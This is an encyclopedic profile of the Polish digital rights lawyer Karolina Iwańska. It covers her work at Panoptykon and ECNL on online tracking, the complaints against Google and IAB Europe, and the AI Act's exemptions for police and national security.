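# Karolina Iwańska: digital rights work at Panoptykon Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law

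## Career and the organisations behind it

Karolina Iwańska is a Polish human rights lawyer who works on European Union rules for online platforms and artificial intelligence. Her earliest known post was at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw NGO that monitors surveillance by states and companies. While there, she held a 2019/20 fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser, to study online advertising. She later joined the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an NGO in The Hague that works on laws affecting civil society, and came to lead its work on EU digital law. In 2026 she won a seat on the forum through which companies, researchers and NGOs advise the EU on its AI legislation.

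Most public information about Iwańska's career comes from short biographies on employer and conference websites, which leave out her education. Neither the biography from CPDP, a yearly Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, nor the Mozilla Foundation's profile *Karolina Iwańska* names a university, degree or bar admission. Both call her a lawyer, but this doesn't show whether she can represent clients in court, because Panoptykon Foundation's *Our team* page gives the title "Lawyer" to an employee who is still a trainee attorney. The same page gives degrees for Panoptykon's own staff but not for Iwańska, whom it lists among the outside experts. Two other people on the page share her surname: Aleksandra Iwańska, who coordinates communication projects, and Kasia Iwańska, who appears in a list of several dozen names near the end.

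### Three EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. These organisations need a legal ground, such as consent, to collect or use it. Anyone can ask an organisation what data it holds on them and why.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries. It came into force on 16 November 2022 and covers advertising, illegal content and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what a user sees next), according to *Dezinformacja w świetle DSA* (2022), an interview from NASK, a Polish state research institute. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU have the heaviest duties and must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society.

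The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses of AI and applies its main safeguards to "high-risk" systems, such as those that police forces use or that help decide who gets welfare. According to ECNL's *Packed with loopholes*, the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. A later law, the AI Omnibus, changes and delays parts of the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and the EU institutions agreed on it in May 2026.

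The Commission presented its omnibus plans, which also affected the GDPR, as simplification. Jahangir reports in *What is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push* that civil society organisations called them the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Iwańska likewise warns, in a statement in ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act*, that weakening the AI Act's safeguards "under the guise of 'simplification'" will harm people's rights.

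### Panoptykon and the Mozilla fellowship

Since 2009, Panoptykon has monitored the state agencies and corporations that collect data in bulk, and it was the first organisation in Poland to do so, according to CPDP's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a profile of its co-founder and president. Its staff investigate how these bodies use the information, publicise abuses and lobby for stricter laws. Some of the team work on the Polish police and secret services, often through the courts. Others work on large technology companies, which are the subject of Iwańska's known work from these years.

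Iwańska's job at Panoptykon overlapped with her Mozilla fellowship, though later biographies tend to list them one after the other. In 2020 the programmers' conference Lambda Days introduced her on its speaker page, *Karolina Iwańska*, as a lawyer at Panoptykon who was "also" a Mozilla fellow for 2019/20. Mozilla's fellows apply methods from fields such as law and engineering to problems like corporate tracking and misinformation, as the foundation explains in *Cultivating public interest technologists*. Her policy fellowship focused on advertising that respects privacy and led to a report in November 2020. Her start date at Panoptykon is unknown.

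Her interest in AI regulation also predates ECNL. In 2021 she and Kamil Grondys, a software architect at Samsung, spoke to engineers at Lambda Days about how to build values into technology. Their talk covered EU regulation and the daily work of a programming team. The reading list included Panoptykon's material on the Commission's white paper on AI, the 2020 consultation document that came before the AI Act, but this doesn't show that she wrote Panoptykon's position.

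EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (October 2021) gives an example of Panoptykon's work. It credits Iwańska, as "Lawyer and Policy Analyst", and Anna Obem, the managing director. Panoptykon and Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, studied the Facebook feed of "Joanna", a young mother who complained of constant advertisements about illness. Of more than 2,000 advertisements over two months, about one in five concerned health, and Facebook had given her 21 health-related "interests". Switching these off hardly helped. Facebook inferred new ones, and after two months the number of disturbing advertisements was back near its starting level. Joanna also used her GDPR right to ask which data lay behind particular advertisements, but had received no meaningful answer by the time of publication.

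The article then turns to the DSA, which Parliament and governments were negotiating at the time. It calls for limits on the use of algorithmic predictions in advertising and recommendations, and for a right to use personalisation systems that the platform does not control. The woman's feed shows that Facebook's controls failed a user who made a determined effort with them, though one case can't show how common the problem is. That one failure was enough for the legal argument that a law can't work by relying on users to adjust settings that don't work.

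Iwańska worked on the wider campaign with others, and it continued after she left. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026) writes that Panoptykon has worked on the harms of recommender systems for nearly a decade. She dates her own manifesto on the subject to 2019 and the fight for a DSA amendment to 2021. Iwańska was at Panoptykon in 2021, but her part in drafting the amendment is not known.

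### The move to ECNL

The October 2021 article is the latest dated evidence of Iwańska at Panoptykon. The earliest dated evidence of her at ECNL is *Packed with loopholes* by Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024), a report on the AI Act from April 2024. She therefore moved between those dates. According to Panoptykon's team page, she held a "similar role" there "until recently", but this does little to narrow the range. The page dates from 2023 or later, because it credits a designer with the foundation's 2023 website, though the entry on Iwańska may well have been copied from an earlier version.

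ECNL started in Hungary, where it supported the first laws on civil society organisations in Central and Eastern Europe, and moved its office to The Hague in 2018, as it recounts in EDRi's *Affiliate in the Spotlight* (2022). It approaches technology through its work on civic space, the legal and practical freedom to associate, assemble, protest and speak, and focuses on how technology expands or restricts that freedom. One success it lists is persuading the UN Human Rights Committee to write an official interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly that protects online gatherings and includes safeguards against internet shutdowns.

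If the police put face recognition cameras at a demonstration, an organisation with Panoptykon's background would naturally start by asking who holds the images, on what legal ground and for how long, while one with ECNL's would start by asking whether people will still turn up. These questions soon overlap, and both organisations have lobbied on the AI Act. The more practical difference is whom they work with. ECNL describes its role as a bridge between policymakers, academics and industry and civil society groups with no background in technology, some of which stay out of the debate because they are "intimidated by words like 'artificial intelligence'".

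Iwańska's first known title at ECNL was Digital Civic Space Advisor. According to her CPDP conference biography, she led ECNL's work on digital rights in the EU, notably its advocacy on the AI Act and the DSA, built partnerships with others in the field, and represented ECNL at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations. Such biographies usually come from the speaker or the employer, so this one describes her duties well but is weak evidence of her influence. "Led" should also be read narrowly, since ECNL's *Team* page listed Marlena Wisniak as Head of Digital in May 2026.

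By then Iwańska's own title had changed to "Senior Legal Advisor - Digital". She was still Digital Civic Space Advisor in December 2024, when she appeared on a podcast from the NGO network Forus (*Digital Futures* (2024)), so her title changed during the next seventeen months. It is unclear whether her duties changed too. Mozilla's profile says she is "currently" at ECNL, but it is undated and gives her old title, so it can't show where she works now.

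ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) announced on 7 July that "ECNL's Karolina Iwanska" would join the Forum. This is the best evidence that she was still at ECNL at the end of the year, and it makes that very likely.

Article 67 of the AI Act creates the Advisory Forum to advise the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. ECNL calls it the only formal body under the Act with a mandated role for civil society. Selection of the members finished nine months after applications closed, so the Forum did not yet exist when the Commission was preparing guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems in the first half of 2026, or while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Omnibus. Of its 174 members, 36 come from registered non-profits. ECNL, which has an interest in the matter, thinks that is too few to balance industry.

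A seat there gives Iwańska a formal channel to the people who apply the Act, but no power over their decisions. On 16 November 2026 the Forum's members adopted rules of procedure and elected its two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. ECNL staff routinely hold such seats, and its *Our partners* page lists staff on expert groups at the Council of Europe, the OECD and the UN, among others.

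### EDRi and joint positions

Iwańska stayed within the same network, EDRi, when she changed employers. EDRi began in June 2002 and had 35 member organisations by 2010, according to EDRi (2010). It now has more than 50 member NGOs, and both Panoptykon and ECNL are full members. ECNL joined in 2021 as an affiliate, as all new members must.

The grades determine who has a say. Under the rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, full members have an equal voice in the network's political positions and a vote at its General Assembly. Affiliates join the strategic discussions without a vote, and EDRi expects them to become full members within two years. Observers, who may be individuals, can also take part in discussions of positions. Between assemblies, some contact takes place on a mailing list, where a member normally has three representatives, an affiliate two and an observer one. Members and affiliates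 agree to comment on EDRi's draft policies as far as they can, to tell the Brussels office when they lobby at EU level, and to follow its policies on confidentiality and on who may speak for EDRi. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, the network also consults civil society groups outside Europe on what a proposed law could mean if other countries copied it.

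Within EDRi, one organisation that knows the subject often writes a text and the others sign it. In March 2022 ECNL published proposals on how the AI Act should treat military and national security uses, one of three sets it had submitted on the draft law. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, Panoptykon and two other groups endorsed them, according to EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022). ECNL was still an EDRi affiliate at the time, so it had no vote in the network.

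That text shows how hard it is to work out what Iwańska herself thinks. It came out under ECNL's name, with no individual author, during the period when her employer is unknown, and both possible employers backed it. She may have helped to write it at ECNL, recommended it to Panoptykon, or had nothing to do with it.

A report from August 2024 is much easier to attribute. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society work on AI, commissioned ECNL to advise NGOs and their funders on the enforcement of the AI Act. The resulting report, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* by Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), has five named authors, all from ECNL, with Iwańska first. In the acknowledgements, they thank members of the AI coalition that EDRi coordinates, EDRi's working group on platforms and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, so some of the recommendations may have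 come from other people.

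## Online tracking and the case for advertising without it

Most of Iwańska's credited work from her Panoptykon years concerns online advertising. Websites can choose which advertisements to show in two basic ways. *Targeted Online* explains that contextual advertising depends on the content of the page, so a site about vintage cars shows every visitor the same advertisements for car enthusiasts. Behavioural advertising depends on a profile of the visitor, which companies build by tracking their online activity. Iwańska has argued that publishers can support themselves financially without this tracking, and that EU law should push them to do so.

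### How real-time bidding works

Szymielewicz and Iwańska (2019), in *Śledzenie i profilowanie w sieci* ("Tracking and profiling online"), explained to Polish readers how tracking pays for websites. Their guide updated a report from 2017, and they talked at length with companies in the trade to write it. Its central part describes real-time bidding, an automated auction that sells "impressions". An impression is one advertisement shown once to one person. The auction takes place while the page loads:

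1. A person opens a page. The website finds the visitor in its database or assigns a new identification number, and tells its advertising server that a space is free.
2. The server passes this on to a supply-side platform, which sells space for publishers. The platform offers the space on an advertising exchange, and usually on several at once.
3. The exchange sends a "bid request" to many demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. The request contains the visitor's number, the address of the page and a category for its content. If the seller has them, it also includes the visitor's location, IP address, year of birth, sex and interests.
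4. The demand-side platforms look up the number in their own records and fetch more data from other companies. They compare the result with the kind of customer the advertiser wants and decide how much to bid, if anything.
5. The highest bidder shows its advertisement and may store the visitor's data.

All this takes about a fifth of a second. The average impression sells for $0.0005, or 50 cents per thousand.

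The privacy problem comes from the bid request, because the losing bidders receive it too. Suppose an exchange sends 200 platforms a request about someone who is reading a page in the category "help for victims of violence", one of the guide's examples. One platform buys the space, but the other 199 also learn that the person with a particular identifying number was reading that page. The request leaves out names and postal addresses, but advertisers have little use for those. They need the number, which lets them recognise the same person again. Phones supply a single advertising identifier. On computers, each company assigns its own number, so the companies match their lists with each other.

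Google's exchange allows only the auction winner to keep the data. Szymielewicz and Iwańska point out that this rule is a contractual promise and that nobody outside the company knows whether or how Google enforces it. The rule is also easy to get around, because a company that bids above the going rate once can win the auction, store the profile, and recognise that person in later auctions.

### The complaints against Google and IAB Europe

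On 28 January 2019, Panoptykon published the guide and filed GDPR complaints with the Polish data protection authority against Google and IAB Europe, the trade association of the online advertising industry (EDRi, *Panoptykon files complaints against Google and IAB*, 2019). Google and the IAB each set the rules for one of the two dominant bidding systems. Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and Michael Veale of University College London had already complained in Ireland and the UK in September 2018.

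Panoptykon Foundation's complaint against IAB Europe, *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* (2019), was made on behalf of Szymielewicz and has a signature block for Małgorzata Szumańska, the foundation's vice-president. Iwańska's name is not in the full text, though she may well have worked on it as one of Panoptykon's lawyers, and she did explain it in public. In the abstract for her 2020 talk at Lambda Days, she blamed the industry's failures on a design that relies on "broadcasting" personal data. Szymielewicz had used almost the same words a year earlier, so Iwańska shared the argument, but the abstract doesn't show who thought of it.

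The hardest legal question was whether IAB Europe was responsible. Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and IAB Europe only wrote technical standards. Panoptykon relied on an EU court ruling about a community of Jehovah's Witnesses. The community had no access to the data its members collected on the people they visited, but the court held it jointly responsible because it organised and coordinated the preaching. Panoptykon argued that the IAB organises the advertising market in a similar way, since it designs the fields in a bid request.

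IAB Europe (2019) answered that this was like blaming road builders for speeding. Szymielewicz (2019) identified a weakness in the comparison in *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening*. The IAB's specification not only allowed bid requests to include identifiers of the user but "strongly recommended" it.

Panoptykon had also tested whether people could find out what the industry knew about them. Between May and December 2018 it sent access requests to Google, data brokers and others. Most refused to hand over the data, saying they had trouble identifying the person. Szymielewicz observed that these companies use identifiers to single people out for advertisements but don't reveal those identifiers to them.

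In an April article for Panoptykon Foundation (2019), Iwańska reported that the Polish authority had referred the complaints to Belgium and Ireland, where IAB Europe and Google have their European headquarters. She explained that Panoptykon had chosen these two targets because the hundreds of smaller companies in the auctions follow rules that Google and the IAB write, often because they have no alternative.

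The Belgian case centred on IAB Europe's Transparency and Consent Framework, the system behind many of the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept cookies. Szymielewicz and Iwańska had criticised it in their guide, which describes a person who accepts tracking at an online pharmacy and then looks up low-fat recipes on a cooking site. The pharmacy sees this and buys space on the cooking site to advertise slimming supplements. The person never agreed to anything on the cooking site and may not connect the advert with the pharmacy visit.

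In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority announced in *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022) that IAB Europe's consent framework broke the GDPR. It fined the organisation €250,000 and gave it two months to present a compliance plan. Iwańska and Evelyn Austin of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom explained the decision in Panoptykon Foundation's *Belgian authority finds IAB Europe’s consent pop-ups incompatible with the GDPR* (2022), which Bits of Freedom also published. The authority ruled the consent invalid because so many companies received the data, and the pop-ups explained so little, that users could not understand what they were agreeing to. It also ruled that companies could not rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent.

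Iwańska and Austin called the decision "momentous" and wrote that it "finally puts an end" to a manipulative practice. This was premature because IAB Europe appealed, and the case continued for three more years. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the string of characters in which the framework records a user's choices can be personal data, and that IAB Europe can be a joint controller of those choices. On 14 May 2025 the Brussels appeal court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025).

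IAB Europe instead stresses that the court rejected the authority's finding that the association is also a joint controller of the data processing inside the bidding system. That rejection matters more to Panoptykon's case than the fine does, because Panoptykon had complained about the broadcasting of data, and the court held IAB Europe responsible only for the records of consent.

The Irish case has moved even more slowly. In May 2019 the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's exchange. AdExchanger's *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* traces the inquiry to the 2018 complaint. Ryan later challenged the Commission's handling of that complaint in court and lost on appeal (Echo Live, *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint*). One of the commissioners then promised preliminary conclusions for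 the first quarter of 2026 (MLex, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*). It is unclear whether they appeared. The €403 million fine that the Data Protection Commission (2026) imposed on Google in September came from a separate inquiry into location data.

### "To Track or Not to Track?"

Iwańska had made slow enforcement part of her argument well before these rulings. Her report *To Track or Not to Track?* came out in November 2020, at the end of her Mozilla fellowship. Panoptykon published it, but the Mozilla Foundation names Iwańska as the author, so it is the best evidence of her own views on advertising.

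According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Toward Privacy-Friendly Digital Ads*, she used discussions with industry insiders, policymakers and civil society experts to develop criteria for advertising that respects human rights and data protection, and surveyed existing alternatives to tracking. She favours contextual advertising, but also accepts limited targeting based on "shallow" observations that publishers collect themselves and users can control. For example, a newspaper might notice that a reader often opens the football pages and show them advertisements for sports shoes, without sharing that information with any other company.

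Publishers keep using tracking even where alternatives exist. The summary in EDRi's *A vicious circle?* (2020) describes publishers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all of them end up worse off. A publisher that tracks its readers has to give intermediaries a large share of the advertising money, but if it stops on its own, it risks losing advertisers to competitors that still track.

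Weak enforcement keeps publishers in this position. When the report came out, authorities in 17 EU jurisdictions were looking into the advertising industry, but the industry carried on as before. Few publishers switched to alternatives because no authority had clearly signalled that excessive tracking was illegal. This left little evidence that the alternatives could make money, which gave publishers even less reason to try them.

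Iwańska proposed changing the rules for everyone at once. She called for enforcement of the GDPR and two new measures. She wanted the ePrivacy Regulation, a law on confidential communications that the EU was then negotiating, to ban tracking and targeting across websites. She also wanted the DSA package to restrict the power of large platforms to gather data.

Iwańska needed both a tracking ban and limits on platforms because of an objection that publishers had already raised. In October 2019, Digiday reported, the European Publishers Council and nine other trade bodies for publishers and advertisers protested against the draft ePrivacy Regulation. They warned that it would damage publishers' advertising revenue and benefit the big platforms, which can easily recognise users without cookies because those users stay logged in. This is a good argument against a tracking ban on its own, but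 a much weaker one against Iwańska's package, because her limits on platforms were meant to stop them from taking most of the advertising budgets. Her plan therefore depended on two separate laws, and passing only the tracking ban could have left publishers worse off.

### Where a euro of advertising goes

According to the summaries of the report, publishers hand over "up to 70%" of their profits to intermediaries. The 70% is almost certainly a share of what advertisers spend, not of publishers' profits, because it matches a 2016 test in which the Guardian bought advertising space in its own newspaper. Of every dollar spent, 30 cents reached the paper and 70 went to intermediaries (Digital Content Next, *Surveillance advertising isn’t just problematic, it eats publisher profits*, 2021).

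Seventy percent of an advertiser's spending is much more than 70% of a publisher's profit. If an advertiser spends €1 and intermediaries keep 70 cents, the publisher receives 30 cents. If the page costs 25 cents to produce, the publisher's profit is 5 cents, and 70% of that is only 3.5 cents. The words "up to" also matter, because a single newspaper's test can't show what publishers usually lose.

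By the same calculation, contextual advertising could earn a publisher more even at a lower price. A publisher that sells space directly, with selling costs of 10%, needs to charge only about 33 cents to keep the same 30 cents. But this saving comes from cutting out the intermediaries, so a publisher that gives up tracking and still sells through the exchanges still pays their fees.

### Does contextual advertising pay?

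Opponents of tracking often cite the Dutch public broadcaster NPO. When it let visitors refuse advertising cookies, 90% did. The advertisements shown to them brought in at least as much money as those shown to visitors who accepted, according to *Can Killing Cookies Save Journalism?*. In January 2020 NPO switched entirely to contextual advertising. Its advertising revenue was 61% higher that month than a year earlier, and 76% higher in February, according to Brave's *New data shows publisher revenue impact of cutting 3rd party trackers*. Brave's later *Update (Six Months of Data)* also reported an increase for the first half of the year.

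These impressive numbers come from a comparison with the previous year, which can't separate the effect of the switch from everything else that changed. The earlier comparison is better because both groups of visitors saw advertisements during the same period, but the visitors chose their own group. NPO is also a national broadcaster whose online videos reach 7.1 million people a month, so a small local newspaper can't count on the same result.

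Other studies, however, have found that publishers lose revenue without cookies. Google found that disabling cookies cut publishers' revenue by more than half, while a team of independent economists found that a cookie raised revenue by only about 4%. *The wrong question in the online advertising privacy debate*, an overview from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, attributes the 4% result to Acquisti and colleagues and reports losses of roughly 6% to more than 50% in other studies.

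Many of the people producing these numbers have a stake in them. Google sells targeted advertising. Brave makes a browser that blocks it, and one of its executives brought the original complaints. The American IAB commissioned *The Socioeconomic Impact of Internet Tracking* (Deighton and Kornfeld, 2020). The 4% estimate has the most independent origin of these, but it comes from a single study.

Studies of today's market can't show how the ban Iwańska proposed would affect publishers' revenue. When a single publisher gives up cookies now, advertisers can spend their money on tracked readers elsewhere. A ban covering every publisher would remove that option and probably make the losses smaller, unless advertisers moved to social networks and search engines instead.

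Iwańska anticipates this difficulty with her vicious circle argument, but the argument also weakens her own case. If evidence is scarce because few publishers have switched, she can't also claim that it shows contextual advertising to be better in general. The summaries include the more careful claim that it "can be" more profitable, which NPO's experience supports. They also include the claim that it can be "equally if not more effective for advertisers", but the revenue figures don't show this because they measure what publishers earn, not what the advertisements sell.

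Industry and civil society also disagree about what "contextual" means, according to *Defining Contextual Advertising* (2024) from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American NGO. IAPP says a typical auction combines the category of the page with the time of day, the type of device, the visitor's location and data about the individual. It is unclear whether an advertisement still counts as contextual if it depends on the reader's city. Any law that favours contextual advertising would have to settle the definition first, or companies could relabel much of what they already do as contextual.

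In October 2021 the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament thanked Iwańska as one of the people who had guided its study of online advertising or given interviews for it. The others included staff of the Guardian, the New York Times and the publisher Axel Springer.

### What became law

The ePrivacy Regulation had been under negotiation since 2017. In February 2021 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position. Iwańska criticised that position in April in an article for Panoptykon Foundation (2021). The Council had weakened the Parliament's ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking. It had also deleted a rule that would have let people refuse tracking once, in their browser settings, instead of on every site.

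Iwańska argued that websites could respect a browser's "do not track" signal because pages already adjust to the visitor's language and screen when they load. Browsers could already send such a signal, but most companies ignored it because no law required them to respect it. Panoptykon, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Open Rights Group led 30 organisations, including Amnesty International, in an open letter that urged members of the Parliament to keep to its existing position. This demand was more modest than the ban on cross-site tracking that Iwańska had proposed five months earlier, probably because negotiations were about to start and the Parliament's position was the best one available.

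In January 2022, shortly before the Parliament voted on the DSA, Panoptykon Foundation published an appeal in which entrepreneurs and NGOs called for an end to invasive advertising. Panoptykon did not credit the appeal to any individual. The final law banned only some of this advertising. Platforms may not target advertisements with profiles that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and they may not show profile-based advertisements to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The ban on using sensitive data covers the kind of health interests that Facebook assigned to "Joanna". Platforms may still profile adults by their hobbies or purchases if they have a legal ground under the GDPR. The bans apply only to online platforms, so they do not cover most advertising on ordinary news sites.

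The ePrivacy Regulation never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it no longer expected the Parliament and the governments to agree. Iwańska's proposed ban on cross-site tracking could no longer be enacted through the regulation, and the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 stayed in force. The Commission has since proposed to change the rules on access to people's devices through the Digital Omnibus, part of the same simplification plans as the AI Omnibus. In February 2026 EDRi (2026) objected that this would leave "modern tracking infrastructures largely untouched", and argued that such changes need a separate, full legislative proposal.

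## The AI Act's exceptions for police and national security

Iwańska wrote mainly about companies at Panoptykon, but at ECNL she has written about governments as much as companies, because the AI Act exempts police forces and intelligence services from some of its most important rules.

In September 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, 68 organisations sent them an open letter, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. ECNL drafted and coordinated it with the European Civic Forum and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). Amnesty International, EDRi and Panoptykon also signed. The organisations wanted lawmakers to reject the Council's proposed exemption for national security, require a fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk system, and remove a clause that would let providers exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules.

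The signatories accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting people's rights, but they objected to a general exemption and wanted each exception assessed separately. They cited Pegasus, spyware that some EU governments had used against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. ECNL had also cited Pegasus in its March 2022 proposals, which EDRi published. ECNL wrote that the spyware was built for national security but that police forces used it too.

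The letter has no individual byline, and it dates from the period when Iwańska's employer is unknown.

### "Packed with Loopholes"

Iwańska did sign the analysis that followed on 3 April 2024, three weeks after the Parliament approved the Act. Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of Liberties, Iwańska of ECNL and Kerttu Willamo of the European Civic Forum wrote it for the three organisations behind the letter. ECNL's web version leaves out their names, and Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* attributes the analysis to ECNL alone. Nothing shows who wrote which part.

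The authors conclude that the Act "fails to effectively protect the rule of law and civic space" and puts industry, security services and the police first. They do credit it with high technical standards for documentation and data quality. They make five criticisms:

- The bans on certain uses of AI have too many exceptions.
- Providers can decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk.
- The rules on fundamental rights impact assessments are weak.
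- National security is exempt.
- Civil society has no guaranteed role in enforcement.

Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, had worked for a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. She similarly said that the Council had watered down the bans. But she defended the Act as a whole, because without it "we would have no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the EU would have been better off with no law, but it doesn't address the criticisms about police and intelligence services, since Geese was talking about industry.

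Some of the exceptions came from police lobbying. Statewatch, an NGO that monitors civil liberties in Europe, describes in *Automating Authority* how an informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, worked to weaken the draft. An internal document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on exceptions for law enforcement. Lobbyists tend to overstate their influence, but the final text contains such exceptions.

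### Four bans and their exceptions

Article 5 of the Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Day and colleagues fear that the exceptions will turn these bans into "empty declarations", and four of the bans show how justified that fear is.

Article 5 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces, except for three purposes. A typical system compares the faces on a live camera feed with a database of wanted people. Police may use such systems to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use them to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison.

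The authors expect these exceptions to harm freedom of assembly, because the authorities could use them to "identify, harass or arrest people taking part in protests". They also worry that governments will use the Act to legitimise systems that national data protection authorities had previously stopped. Their concern about protests makes sense because cameras have to scan everyone at a demonstration to find one murder suspect.

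But Article 5 also sets conditions that the analysis mostly leaves out. A country must first pass a law that allows such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Day and colleagues write that police can also skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, but the Act is less clear. It explicitly lets police postpone approval and registration of the system, but it has no such wording for the assessment. Still, the assessment is a condition of approval, so police who start before approval might start before the assessment too.

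**Biometric categorisation.** The Act bans systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The paper describes a "blanket exception for law enforcement", and Article 5 does say the ban does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". But a court could read this phrase more narrowly, as covering only the sorting of images that police already hold lawfully, because the same sentence deals with labelling and filtering such collections.

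Iwańska and her co-authors cite the cameras that France authorised for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but this example is weaker than their legal point. According to Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, the cameras monitored crowds for "abnormal behavior". A camera that detects a crowd surge doesn't infer anyone's religion, so the ban would probably not have covered it even without the police exception. ECNL staff also disagree about whether the Act prohibits such cameras. Iwańska and her co-authors wrote that it would not prohibit them in law enforcement, while Prabu and Wisniak, who both work at ECNL, describe the French plan as prohibited.

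The AI Act bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police, migration authorities and courts may still do so, although the Act classes these systems as high-risk. Day and colleagues object that the science is doubtful and the harm well documented, citing the use of biometric lie detectors on asylum seekers.

This is their best argument about the bans. The Act's own preamble raises serious doubts about the science behind emotion recognition. If the technology is too unreliable to judge whether an employee is bored, it is hard to see why a border guard should use it to judge whether a refugee is lying, especially since a mistake could harm the refugee much more.

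The Act's ban on predictive policing covers systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It doesn't cover predictions about places, such as which neighbourhood will have the most burglaries. According to the analysis, the ban also doesn't apply when the system supports a police officer's assessment.

The exception is narrower than that summary suggests, because Article 5 requires the human assessment to rest already on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. If a system marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts, an officer can't make this legal just by agreeing with the result. But if the man's fingerprints were on a broken window, the officer could use a system to help assess his involvement. The word "solely" is a bigger problem, because a developer could argue that adding one more kind of data takes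 a system outside the ban. Statewatch warns more generally that AI can reinforce discrimination in policing while making it look objective.

The authors also criticise the Act for not banning any uses of AI specific to migration. Authorities may use AI for risk assessments at borders and to forecast migration movements, which the authors fear will help authorities push people back. AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply with the Act until 2030.

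### The national security exemption

The exceptions to Article 5 come with conditions, but Article 2(3) exempts a system from the entire Act if its use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private companies as well as intelligence services.

Day and colleagues call the result of the national security exemption a "rights-free zone". A government could cite national security to introduce a system that Article 5 bans, such as mass biometric surveillance, and would not have to apply any of the Act's safeguards. They argue that such a broad exemption conflicts with the EU treaties and the Court of Justice's case law, which require a case-by-case assessment under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

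They also complain that the exemption appeared in the last stages of secret negotiations. This is true of the final text, but the Council's compromise text under the Slovenian presidency, in the second half of 2021, already contained the idea.

The governments have a serious legal argument for the exemption. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU has only the powers its members give it, and they deliberately kept this one. On this view, the exemption mostly confirms an existing limit. There is also a practical argument that an intelligence service would risk revealing its methods if it had to describe its systems to outside regulators, and that national courts and parliaments can supervise it instead.

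In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis for the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou (2024) tests this argument against the Court's case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of communications data, the Court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activities. If a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, so Vogiatzoglou thinks it arguably contradicts the Court's reading of the treaties, which ranks above the Act.

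This only partly supports Iwańska and her co-authors. Their argument is strong where a government makes a company hand over data, but much weaker where an intelligence service builds and runs its own system, because the treaty gives the EU little power to act there. Many cases will fall between these two. For example, a company that sells face recognition software to an intelligence service does so by choice, unlike a telephone company that has to store its customers' data. Prabu and Wisniak themselves treat as an open question whether the rulings on electronic communications extend to AI.

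The Court has also tried to define national security as concerning activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its people. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. Ordinary crime and unrest, even when serious, belong to "public security", which the AI Act covers. Vogiatzoglou finds this distinction hard to apply in practice because the two definitions overlap and intelligence services increasingly work with the police. A developer can't know in advance which kind of threat a customer will use the system against.

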